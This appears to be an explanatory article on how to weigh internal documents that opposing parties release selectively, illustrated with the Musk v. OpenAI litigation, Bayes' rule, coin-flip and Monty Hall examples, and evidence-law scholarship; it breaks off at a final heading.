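# Weighing selectively disclosed evidence from opposing parties in technology disputes

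## Document releases and how evidence changes a probability

When a dispute over a technology company reaches court or the press, outsiders learn much of what happened from internal records such as emails, chat messages, meeting notes and sometimes a founder's diary. They almost never see the complete records, only a few pages, usually picked by someone who wants to win. Readers then have to decide how far a document should change their minds when it may be genuine but one side chose it because it hurts the other. Statisticians, economists who model persuasion and scholars of courtroom evidence have all worked on parts of this problem.

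In *Musk v. OpenAI*, for example, Elon Musk, who helped found the AI developer OpenAI in 2015, sued it and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for betraying what he says was a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control. Both sides published internal records to support their accounts. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form did not reach the accusations themselves, The Decoder (2026) reported.

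### How internal documents get out

Many document releases start in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand relevant documents to the other. One side's lawyers request documents, and the other side's lawyers search their client's files, decide what answers the requests, and hold back what they regard as privileged, such as confidential legal advice. If the two sides disagree about an item, a judge decides. In October 2025, according to the legal news service MLex (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers backed an order that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever produce a memo about Brockman, which the company's board had reviewed before it fired Altman in 2023. Discovery gives the opposing lawyers a large set of documents but does not make them public, and a court order often bars the lawyers from sharing the confidential parts.

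The public first sees the material when those lawyers file a motion. To persuade the judge, they choose which lines to quote and which pages to attach as exhibits. Musk's lawyers did this with Brockman's private journal, which they had obtained through discovery. At trial the judge filters the material again under rules about what jurors may hear, so the jury and the public may see different sets of documents. The Next Web, a technology news site, described a text about settling that Musk sent Brockman two days before the trial. Anyone could read it in a court filing, but the jurors never saw it because the judge had ruled settlement talks inadmissible.

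Parties often file their most sensitive exhibits under seal, where only the court and the lawyers can read them, and the judge later decides which to release. For *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the journalist Heath (2026) went through thousands of pages unsealed in January 2026, including parts of sworn depositions by Altman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Even a release of that size is only a selection from the documents the parties could have drawn on. The judge represents neither side but can only unseal what the lawyers chose to file, and Heath then picked highlights from what was unsealed. Judges can also restrict public access. In April 2026, Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had closed a hearing to the public without giving a reason.

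A company can skip all this and publish on its own website, where it alone chooses the documents, their order and what to cut. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) covered the first such post in this dispute, which OpenAI published in March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit, and which used Musk's own emails against him. That December, OpenAI (2024) went further and published a long series of emails and text messages under its own headings, with some passages blacked out.

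In a leak, at least two people choose what becomes public. An employee copies the documents they can access and think are important, which may cover only a small part of the company. A journalist then decides what to publish. Neither has to justify their choices to a judge, and the company can often say little in reply without releasing more documents.

One document can pass along several of these routes, and each may excerpt it differently. Brockman's journal went from Brockman to Musk's lawyers in discovery, and from there into a filing. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, traced its public appearance to newly unsealed court papers. Press stories such as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* drew on a court document posted on X. OpenAI then published longer extracts of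 its own. Readers at each of these points saw a different selection from the journal.

### Authentic, complete, representative

A released document can mislead because it is fake, because someone cut it, or because it is unrepresentative of the archive it came from. Each is worth checking separately in any release, since a document can be authentic and complete but still unrepresentative.

People argue loudest in public about authenticity, especially after a leak, but it is the easiest of the three to settle. Computer files carry dates and senders, and a witness can confirm under oath that they wrote a message. In the Musk case there was little to dispute, since OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprinted lines that Musk's lawyers had quoted from the journal and marked them in blue. Many readers establish that a page is real and then assume that it proves what the person presenting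 it says it proves.

Quotations can be incomplete to different degrees. They can omit words from a sentence, the paragraph around it, or the earlier emails in a thread. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking snippets and responded with longer extracts, one of which still has a gap where OpenAI left something out. Even a whole journal entry leaves out the rest of the journal, so there is no natural point at which a quotation becomes complete. But readers can detect many cuts from ellipses and black bars, or by comparing the quotation with a longer version when one is available.

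Representativeness is harder to establish, and having the full text doesn't help. Suppose a product team writes 200,000 messages in a year, and in one of them an engineer tells a friend, "we are lying to people about this." The other side's lawyers publish the whole conversation, authentic and complete. The reader still cannot tell whether twenty colleagues wrote the same thing that month or one tired person was exaggerating. To find out, the reader would need the team's other messages, and will probably never see them. This is why the worst mistakes tend to come after everyone has agreed that the document is real.

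### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how far a document should move someone, it helps to have a way of writing down where they stood before. Odds do this well. Odds of 1:4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

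The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Kaplow (2013), a legal scholar, describes it as how strongly information supports one hypothesis over another.

Suppose a reader puts the odds at 1:4 that managers at a firm knew before launch that their product was unsafe, then sees an email in which an engineer warns a manager about a fault. Assume such an email would turn up in 60% of cases where the managers knew of a real danger, and in 20% of cases where they did not, since engineers also warn about many problems that turn out not to be serious. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. That is a large increase, but the reader should still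 think the claim slightly more likely to be false than true.

A second reader, who has followed the firm for years and distrusts it, starts at 4:1. The same email takes that reader to 12:1, or about 92%. Both readers correctly multiplied their odds by three, so people who still disagree after reading the same document may both have read it correctly.

The 20% is the least reliable number in this example. It is an estimate of how often an email this damning would turn up if the accusation were false, which people seldom consider when they read one.

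### Relevance in American evidence law

American courts use nearly the same idea to decide whether evidence is relevant. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401 (U.S. Code, *Rules of Evidence*, 2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to raise or lower the probability of a fact that matters to the case. In *Modeling Relevance*, the law professor Lempert (1977) put this in Bayesian terms, calling evidence logically relevant when its likelihood ratio differs from one.

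Lempert's main example is a blood stain. The jurors think guilt and innocence equally likely, odds of 1:1. They then learn that the criminal left type A blood at the scene, that the defendant has type A, and that half the possible suspects do too. The match is certain if the defendant did it and has a 50% chance if someone else did, so the ratio is 2 and the odds of guilt rise to 2:1. Lempert also imagines a defendant who supports the liberal candidate in a conservative town where one voter in ten does. If liberals are no more likely than anyone else to commit the crime, the chance that the defendant is a liberal is 0.1 whether the defendant or someone else did it. The ratio is then 1, and the odds don't change even if the news annoys the jury.

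Under Rule 401, a document can be relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. Documents with likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 500 can both meet that test, so the public learns very little about how much an email proves when a judge calls it relevant.

Lempert did not want jurors to calculate probabilities. He accepted Tribe's objections in *Trial by Mathematics* that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of such methods in court and that the methods conflict with other purposes of a trial. Lempert kept the equation as an aid to thinking. The 60% and 20% above are also aids to thinking. Nobody has measured them, but they show which quantities a reader is guessing.

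The equation helps show where the guesses go wrong. In one of Lempert's examples, 1 in 500 people who commit assault are heroin addicts, against 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Addiction is rare in both groups, but the evidence doubles the odds of guilt because the ratio is 2. If a juror wrongly believes that the second figure is 1 in 10,000, the odds go up twentyfold. The juror's only mistake is about how common addiction is among the innocent. Readers of corporate email can make the same mistake if they know little about ordinary companies' email. Lempert adds that this kind of error matters most when the evidence is of middling strength. Treating a ratio of 2 as 20 can change a verdict, while treating 100 as 1,000 usually doesn't.

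Another of his examples concerns a defendant who pleads guilty and later withdraws the plea. Jurors who hear of the plea will probably compare how often guilty people plead guilty, perhaps between 10% and 90% of the time, with how often innocent people do, perhaps one time in a thousand. Those figures give a ratio of at least 100. But a guilty person is much less likely to plead guilty and then withdraw the plea than simply to plead guilty, so Lempert thinks the correct ratio is far closer to one. Readers make the same mistake when they weigh part of a quotation without the rest.

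Lempert defines his ratio in terms of the probability that the evidence would be *presented to the jury*. In a footnote he assumes, for that part of the article, that this equals the probability that the evidence *exists*. The assumption does little harm for a blood test, but it can do a lot of harm for an email that a hostile party selected from an archive, because such an email could exist without anyone choosing to make it public.

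### Three simple responses

Most people take a document like this at face value, discount it, or ignore it. In the example of the engineer's warning, a reader who takes the email at face value uses the full ratio of 3 and goes from 20% to 43%. A reader who discounts it might cut the ratio to 1.5 and end at about 27%. A reader who ignores it sets the ratio to 1 and stays at 20%.

A face-value reading treats the document as if it had been picked at random from the archive. It has some merit, because people often write more frankly in private than in press releases, and a document is no less genuine because an opponent found it. Parties encourage this reading of their own selections. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, who said after the judge sent the case to trial that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence"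 of "knowingly false assurances" by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI describes its web page on the dispute as a collection of "the facts and key events", then immediately attributes Musk's conduct to jealousy.

Sensible people discount selectively disclosed evidence, as they do advertisements and job references, but they usually decide how much to discount it from a vague feeling of suspicion. A reader who always discounts by half treats a page that a lawyer picked from ten the same as one picked from a million.

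An ugly document released by an opponent is evidence of wrongdoing unless the opponent would have found something just as ugly in the files of a company that had done nothing wrong. That depends on what they were looking for and how much they had to search. The case for ignoring the document is that a determined opponent with enough email will always find something ugly. If that is true even of innocent companies, the likelihood ratio is one and the reader is right not to change their estimate.

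## The rule by which a document was chosen

When an opponent releases a document, the reader learns that the document exists and that the opponent picked it when they could have released something else, or nothing. A party's disclosure rule is the procedure by which it decides what to release and what to keep back. The rule can be as formal as a court order to hand over every message containing a certain word, or as loose as a lawyer's habit of quoting whatever sounds worst. Either way, the evidence to put into Bayes' rule is that this party, following this rule, showed the reader this document. A reader who uses the document alone assumes that the rule makes no difference, as Lempert did in his footnote.

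The evidence from Brockman's journal includes the fact that Musk's lawyers, who wanted to win, picked these lines. A reader who believes they went through the whole journal and quoted the worst can infer that the rest probably contains nothing much worse, but a reader who believes they saw only a few pages learns nothing about the rest.

### Ten coin flips

Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the problem with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay posted on the reasoning forum LessWrong. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times in private and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky concludes that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

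Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, worked out two cases involving a coin biased towards either heads or tails. A head has probability 2/3 if the coin is heads-biased and 1/3 if it is tails-biased, so each head doubles the odds of a heads bias and each tail halves them. In the first case, the speaker decides before flipping to report the fourth, sixth and ninth flips however they land. The listener can then treat those flips as if they had watched them, so three heads raise the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%.

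Now suppose the speaker says the same words, again truthfully, but reports every head and only heads. The listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, because the speaker would have reported any heads. The three heads double the odds three times and the seven tails halve them seven times, giving odds of 8:128, or 1:16, a probability of about 6%.

Lawyers behave more like a speaker who wants the listener to believe the coin is biased toward heads and has room for three examples. If this speaker picks three heads at random, the listener learns only that there were at least three. A heads-biased coin produces at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a tails-biased coin does so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the probability of a heads bias is 59%. With thousands of flips, either coin would supply three heads, and the probability would fall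 to 50%. But if the speaker always names the earliest three heads, and names flips 4, 6 and 9, the listener can infer that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails and knows nothing about the tenth. The odds of a heads bias are then 8 to 64, a probability of 11%.

| Speaker's disclosure rule | What the listener can infer | Odds of a heads bias | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flips 4, 6 and 9, however they land | Three heads | 8:1 | 89% |
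| Picks three heads at random | At least three heads | 1.4:1 | 59% |
| Names the earliest three heads | Three heads and six tails | 1:8 | 11% |
| Names every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1:16 | 6% |

### Monty Hall's doors

The best-known example of the same problem comes from the game show *Let's Make a Deal*, which Monty Hall hosted. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant told readers of *Parade* that the contestant should switch. According to *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), she estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, and close to 1,000 of the critics signed with a PhD.

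Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a formula that works for any host. If the car is equally likely to be behind each door at the start, it reduces to a likelihood ratio:

odds of door 2 against door 1 = P(host opens door 3 if the car is behind door 2) ÷ P(host opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1)

In the usual version of the Monty Hall problem, the host must open a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat, and chooses at random if two doors qualify. If the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time. The host is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so switching wins two times in three, as vos Savant wrote.

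The answer depends on the host's habits. A host who opens door 3 whenever the rules allow it is certain to open it in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the two doors are equally good. The doors are also equally good if the host opens door 3 without regard to what is behind it and happens to reveal a goat. A hostile host might open a second door only when the contestant has picked the car. The ratio is then zero, and switching always loses.

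Hall demonstrated this to Tierney with a game at his dining table. Under the usual rule, ten rounds of sticking won four cars and ten rounds of switching won eight. Hall then reread vos Savant's column and noticed that it did not require the host to offer a switch. From then on, when the contestant picked a wrong door, Hall opened it. When the contestant picked the right one, he showed a goat behind another door and encouraged a switch. At one point he offered up to $5,000 for *not* switching, which convinced the contestant that the car must be behind the other door. The contestant stopped winning. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard statistician, told Tierney that strictly the question has no answer unless one knows the host's motivation.

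Mueser and Granberg think people find the Monty Hall problem hard because understanding the host's procedure requires considering things that do not happen in the story, such as which door the host would have opened if the car had been elsewhere. Readers of a leaked email have the same difficulty, because they have to think about which other emails the same source might have released if the accusation were false.

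Mueser and Granberg also treat the show as a contest between opponents. If the contestant would ever switch, a hostile host will offer the switch only when the first door hides the prize. The contestant's best policy is therefore to stick with the first door, whatever the host reveals. Mueser and Granberg suggest that the many people who refuse to switch may be using a habit that serves them well against knowledgeable adversaries. Readers who ignore everything an opponent releases follow much the same policy.

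### When the bare fact is enough

Under what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, people should base their probabilities on everything they know, including how they came to know it. The statistician Glenn Shafer set a stricter condition in a 1985 article, arguing that Bayesian updating on a piece of news is legitimate only if a protocol fixed beforehand included that news among the things a person might learn.

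In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls a 1972 graduate seminar where he noticed that Bayes's essay treats two situations alike. In one, a game settles event B and then event A, and the players know the chance of A once B has happened. In the other, A is already settled when the players hear about B. Shafer objected that the same calculation works in the second situation only if the way the news arrived had nothing to do with A. Internal documents always reach the public in the second way. Whether managers knew about a fault was settled years before anyone outside read their emails, and what they knew may well affect which emails become public.

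Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, illustrates this with someone watching ten coin flips. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and one could define 2 to the power of 1,024 different facts about them, a number with 309 digits. But before the last flip lands, the person can only be in one of 1,023 positions, each fixed by the flips so far. Almost none of the definable facts is something the person could learn on its own, so it is an illusion to think one has a method for updating on any fact whatever.

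Bayesians usually reply that people should condition on having learned the fact as well as on the fact itself. Shafer answers that this requires a probability model of the whole learning process, which often nobody can supply. He concludes that updating is one limited tool and that people need other ways of weighing evidence they did not anticipate. He is right about leaks, since nobody lists beforehand what might leak. But the reader still has to judge the leaked page, and a rough guess at the rule by which it was chosen is better than silently assuming that the rule has no effect.

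Sometimes the rule has no effect. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) studies when a person can safely update on what a message says, ignoring how the message was chosen. The condition is that the speaker must be equally likely to send the message in every situation in which it would be true. Statisticians call this "coarsening at random", where a coarse message is one that narrows down the possibilities without settling on one.

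*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ignoring how a statement was chosen leads to the wrong probability. Someone rolls a fair die and announces either "it is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it is 3, 4, 5 or 6". After a 3 or a 4 both announcements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. A listener who hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" will probably put the chance of a 3 at one in four. But in 6,000 rolls, the speaker will make that announcement about 3,000 times, after roughly 1,000 ones, 1,000 twos, 500 threes and 500 fours. The chance of a 3 is therefore 500 in 3,000, or one in six. The listener's answer would be right if the announcement were equally likely after each of the four numbers, but it is certain after a 1 or a 2 and has only a 50% chance after a 3 or a 4.

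Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only if the possible messages never overlap, so that only one message is true in any situation. If a regulator requires a firm to state the quarter in which a product first failed a test, a truthful firm can give only one answer, and the reader can take it at face value. By contrast, a litigant choosing exhibits could publish any of thousands of genuine pages, whether or not the accusation is true.

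Readers can also use overlapping messages without correction if chance decides which part of the truth is disclosed. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that picks a sensor at random and reports whatever it detects. An auditor who picked one month at random and published every message from that month would be doing the same thing.

Readers usually cannot tell from a set of documents whether the selection was harmless, so to trust it they need to know how the documents were chosen. Grünwald and Halpern report a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set of message frequencies is consistent with coarsening at random. They add that in many cases coarsening at random can hold only if some outcome that seemed possible has no chance of occurring, which a reader may have good reason to reject.

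### Guessing the rule

In most disputes, the parties don't announce a rule for choosing what to disclose, and a litigant who did would not be believed. The reader can still list the plausible rules and give each a probability. To find the chance of seeing a report if a claim is true, the reader multiplies the chance under each rule by that rule's probability and adds the results. The reader then repeats the calculation assuming the claim is false, and divides the first total by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

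Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to follow one of two rules. Under the first, the speaker draws three flip numbers by lot before flipping and reports how those flips land. Under the second, the speaker names every head. In 100,000 runs of each rule with a heads-biased coin, the first would produce the report "flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads" about 247 times and the second about 14 times. With a tails-biased coin, the numbers are about 31 and 217. The totals are 261 for the heads-biased coin and 248 for the tails-biased one, so the report barely changes the odds, and the probability of a heads bias is 51%. A listener certain that the speaker draws by lot would get odds of 8:1, or 89%. At 90% confidence, the odds fall to about 4.5:1, or 82%.

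Davis stresses that the weights matter more than the arithmetic. Selective reporting cannot fool a listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report, but a listener who assumes the wrong rule can arrive at a probability of 89% when the correct one is 6%. In Davis's example, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. A reporter who mentions only those tails can convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

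A little doubt about how the evidence was chosen gives the listener only limited protection. Suppose the listener is choosing between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands tails 99% of the time, and hears of 100 tails. If they are certain that the reporter chose the flips at random, the odds in favour of tails are 99 to the hundredth power. If they allow a 1% chance that the reporter was picking out tails, the odds fall to roughly 70:1. If the coin in fact favours heads, the listener is still almost 99% sure of something false, because they were not nearly suspicious enough.

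Checking one source against others helps when only a few people are selective about which facts they report. Davis notes that if Helga reports more heads than everyone else, listeners can allow for it. But sometimes a whole group selects in the same direction. Davis imagines a city with two factions where people face punishment if they report more than one fact that suits the other side for every three that suit their own. Each resident can be truthful and well-meaning, and newcomers who trust them will still get a distorted picture. Something similar could happen among employees of one company who all leak to the same reporters.

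Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because listeners who can see how the evidence was selected can correct for it. By that standard, a legal brief is safer to read than a company web page, because readers know that a brief argues for one side. They may be less careful with the page on the dispute that OpenAI presents as a plain record.

Another approach is to prepare for the worst rule. Van Ommen and colleagues assume that a quizmaster chooses the rule to make the listener's prediction as bad as possible, and look for the prediction that does best in that case. For the die, after "1, 2, 3 or 4", that prediction puts one-third each on 1 and 2 and one-sixth each on 3 and 4. This method needs no guess about the speaker, but the answer can depend on how one scores a bad prediction. Van Ommen and colleagues also acknowledge that real speakers seldom try to be as uninformative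 as possible. A company, for example, may want to present its results in the best light. A hostile litigant also has a definite aim, and a reader who knows which conclusion the litigant wants can usually do better than one who prepares for the worst rule.

### How hard the calculation can get

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in the LessWrong post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that even a reader who can predict what a speaker will say next may be unable to work out what to believe. Demski considers a listener who hears one statement after another and is certain that whatever the speaker asserts is true. This listener gives at least a little probability to every rule for producing statements that a computer program could follow, and never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one. Demski shows that no program could calculate such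 a listener's beliefs.

In the argument, a speaker recites theorems of arithmetic. After hearing enough of them, the listener will be almost sure that the speaker is reciting theorems. The listener must then give a high probability to every statement that the speaker will eventually recite, and a low one to its negation. If a program could calculate those probabilities, it could separate the statements provable in arithmetic from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do that for all statements.

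Demski's theorem is about an ideal listener who considers every computable rule and hears statements of any complexity. A person reading court filings considers four or five rules and a claim such as "the managers knew", and can do the calculation on paper. Rough corrections may therefore still be useful, but the theorem means that there is no perfect general method for readers to approximate, and that a practical reader must keep the list of rules short. A short list may leave out the rule the party followed, which puts the reader in the position of Davis's trusting listener.

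### "That was filtered"

Learning about disclosure rules gives people an excuse to reject unwelcome evidence, and Yudkowsky warns against answering every argument one dislikes with "that argument was filtered." He reasons that someone annoyed by an argument has usually followed the subject already and knows the best points on their own side. An opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to think their side has evidence they haven't heard, so they still have to deal with the facts the opponent raised. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to be careful.

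Selective disclosure is harder to correct for with private documents than with public arguments. A person who has followed a lawsuit for years may know every argument in it and still have seen almost none of the emails. When a new email comes out, they have good reason to think the archive holds others that would change how it should be read. But they can't say how strong that reason is without a view about the rule by which the email was chosen.

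Filtering doesn't always weaken a document as evidence. The engineer's emailed warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the opposing lawyers search everything and publish any such warning they find, readers see the email whenever it exists, whether or not the managers knew, so the ratio is still 3. A reader who wants to lower the ratio needs a better reason than the lawyers' bias, and should be willing to lower it by the same amount when the email helps their own side.

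### Leaving evidence out

In principle, a reader who knows the disclosure rule loses nothing on average by looking at more evidence, because they can correct for the selection. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 nevertheless allows American judges to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. People often justify this by saying that jurors reason badly, but Bull and Watson (2018) argue in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* that exclusion can make sense even when everybody in court reasons perfectly.

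In their example, a prosecutor accuses a man of robbing a shop at 10:00 p.m., and a surveillance video shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have done both by driving fast. Suppose such a video exists for 30% of innocent defendants and 10% of guilty ones. If jurors always saw the video when it existed, seeing it would triple the odds of innocence. But the defendant, who knows whether he did it, decides whether to show it. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that it comes out even if he doesn't want it to, perhaps because his lawyer insists. Then, if the video exists, the probability that jurors see it is between 10% and 100% for an innocent defendant, and in the same range for a guilty one.

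The jurors have to guess at those probabilities. If they think that innocent defendants always show the video and guilty ones show it only when forced, the odds of innocence go up thirtyfold. If they think that only a guilty man would have an alibi so ready, they reverse the two figures, and the odds fall to about a third of what they were. The worst case occurs when the guesses don't match. An innocent defendant expects suspicious jurors and keeps the video back, while a guilty one expects trusting jurors and shows it. If the jurors are in fact trusting, they multiply the odds of innocence by thirty when they should have cut them by two-thirds. This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly on their guesses about the others.

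Stronger evidence removes the problem. Suppose the video shows him at the stadium at 9:55, and only one guilty defendant in a thousand could have such a video, because of a clock error. The video's existence multiplies the odds of innocence by 300, and even the most suspicious jurors would raise them thirtyfold. Every defendant who has the video will want to show it, so the jurors can rely on the figure of 300.

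Bull and Watson conclude that a court worried about the worst case should exclude a document when the jurors' guesses about why the litigant disclosed it could outweigh what its existence proves, and they interpret Rule 403 this way. They find that the court should sometimes admit two documents only as a pair, because jurors who see one must also guess whether the other exists. Their test excludes evidence that would usually help in order to avoid the cases where it does great harm. Their model also has only one litigant, with no opponent who could explain the litigant's strategy to the jury. The problem is smaller when people in court know one another's habits. In their 2017 draft, Bull and Watson mention that lawyers consider the exclusion unnecessary when a judge decides the case alone.

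The public has no judge to remove misleading documents, but readers can make their own rules about what to ignore, as some investors do. Before it collapsed in 2001, the energy company Enron was repeatedly praised as the most innovative corporation in America. The praise was genuine, but it drew attention away from the risks the company was taking. An investor might ignore such praise and use only audited accounts and statements that could get the company sued if they were wrong. The reasoning is that if a fact reaches people mainly because someone expected it to mislead them, using it will on average make their beliefs worse, while ignoring it at least does no damage.

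Ignoring a report can distort a reader's estimate a little or a lot, depending on the report. Suppose a listener cannot tell whether the speaker draws three flips by lot or names every head. If the speaker mentions three heads, a listener who ignores the report stays at 50%, while the full calculation gives 51%. But if the speaker mentions eight heads, they must be naming every head, so the other two flips are tails. The odds of a heads bias are then 64:1, and a listener who ignores the report stays at 50% when they should be at 98%.

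Ignoring whatever an opponent releases would also suit any company with something to hide, because it would have nothing to fear from discovery. The policy only works if readers choose what to ignore before they see which side it hurts. Anyone who disregards the lines from Brockman's journal because Musk's lawyers picked them has to disregard the Musk emails that OpenAI picked.

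## Choosing the most telling documents from a large archive

A party's archive is every document it could have drawn on, whether released or not. The larger the archive, the less a single damaging document from it proves.

### One damaging document among many

Suppose an accuser searches the other side's archive and publishes a damaging message whenever there is one to find. The reader then learns only that the archive holds at least one. Let p be the chance that any one message is damaging if the accusation is true, and q the chance if it is false. If the accusation is true, each message is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all N messages in the archive are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one damaging message is whatever remains. The same steps with q give the chance if the accusation is false, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

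[1 − (1 − p)^N] ÷ [1 − (1 − q)^N]

In this example, p = 10% and q = 2%, so people at a guilty company write such things five times as often as people at an innocent one. The reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is guilty.

| Messages in the archive | Chance of at least one if the accusation is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
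| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.15 | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Once an archive has 100 messages, even an innocent company will usually have written something damaging, so the reader learns almost nothing when someone finds it. A reader who takes the message at face value would still use a ratio of 5 in every row.

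A damning message can be meaningful evidence even when it comes from a large archive. Suppose a product team writes 200,000 messages in a year, and one reads "we are lying to people about this." Suppose also that a message that blunt turns up once in 100,000 messages at a company that is lying, and once in a million at a company that is not. The chance that the team's archive holds at least one is then 86% if they are lying and 18% if they are not, so the find is 4.8 times as likely if they are lying. The useful quantity is N times q, the number of such messages expected in an innocent archive of that size. It is 0.2 here, so the find means something, whereas it was 2 in the archive of 100 messages above, where the find meant very little.

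The formula holds only if the messages are independent, meaning that one damaging message doesn't change the probability that another is damaging. Real email comes in threads, and one argument can produce thirty angry replies in an afternoon. If the 100 messages are really ten threads of ten, and each thread is either entirely damaging or entirely harmless, the archive is equivalent to one with ten independent messages. The ratio is then 3.6, and a reader who used 1.15 would discount the evidence too much.

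Habits shared across a company also break independence. In an office where everyone is sarcastic, q is high for every message, and an outsider may not know it. People who know they are doing something wrong may stop writing it down, which lowers p. If they are careful enough, p falls below q, and a guilty company's archive looks cleaner than an innocent one's.

### When the worst find is mild

A convincing case is still some evidence even when the person who built it had already decided what to prove. For many false accusations, a determined lawyer with a normal budget will search the files and find nothing persuasive. A persuasive find is therefore at least a little more likely when the accusation is true.

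The same reasoning can help the accused. Suppose the accuser has read all 100 messages in the earlier example and found nothing damaging. An innocent company's archive would be that clean about 13% of the time and a guilty company's about three times in 100,000, so the result favours the accused by roughly 5,000 to 1.

Accusers usually publish the worst document they have, even when it is only a grumpy remark of the sort people write everywhere. If their search was thorough and hostile, the reader can infer that nothing else in the archive is worse. Statisticians call data like this censored, because they know only that the unseen values lie below some limit.

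The weight of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was. If the reader allows a 10% chance that the accuser's lawyers never saw the relevant files, and so would have found nothing in any case, the ratio of 5,000 drops to about 2.2. Even a 1% chance lowers it to 14. The worst message may be missing for ordinary reasons. It may be privileged or under a court order that keeps it confidential, or the company may have deleted it. Lawyers also look for what helps their legal claim, so a team trying to prove a broken promise might pass over an appalling message about product safety. They may also be saving their best exhibit for trial.

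If the most damaging documents an accuser presents are weak, that is good evidence for the accused after full discovery and a trial in which the accuser had every reason to use the worst material, but poor evidence in the first week after a leak.

### Number and rate

The ratio of 1.15 for an archive of 100 messages applies when a reader knows only that a damaging message exists. Knowing how many there are lets the reader judge guilt much better. If the accuser publishes every damaging message, a guilty company should yield about ten and an innocent one about two, and each additional damaging message multiplies the odds of guilt by 5.4.

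| Damaging messages among 100 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 to 1 against the accusation |
| 1 | 900 to 1 against |
| 5 | about even |
| 10 | 4,600 to 1 in favour |

A single damaging email can thus be strong evidence in the accused's favor, if the accuser would have published any others. If the accuser picked one as an illustration and may have nine more, the ratio goes back to 1.15, even though the reader sees the same email.

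The large numbers in the table assume that the messages are independent and that p and q are known exactly, and neither is true in a real dispute. Ten messages from one thread are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If readers underestimate how often innocent people write damaging messages, a high count will badly mislead them. But the direction of the inference stays the same even when these assumptions are off by a good deal, and two or three damaging messages from a big, well-searched archive are often fewer than an innocent company would produce.

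The number of damaging messages is useful only alongside the size of the archive. Ten in an archive of 100 point strongly to guilt, while ten in an archive of 1,000 are half as many as the innocent company in this example would write. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, show how hand-picking hides this proportion. In their example, one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. An advocate arguing for a high number shows only 9s, and the opponent shows only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, an audience that simply averages them gets 6.5.

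Cao and Sun propose giving each side an equal number of slots, assigning each slot to a particular observation in advance, and leaving it empty if that side withholds the observation. The advocate of high numbers can then fill only a fifth of their slots, while the opponent fills four-fifths, and the average returns to 5. This shows how rare the 9s are, because neither side can fill an empty slot with another 9. Litigants' exhibit lists, by contrast, have no empty slots for the documents they withhold.

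### Showing the best few of many

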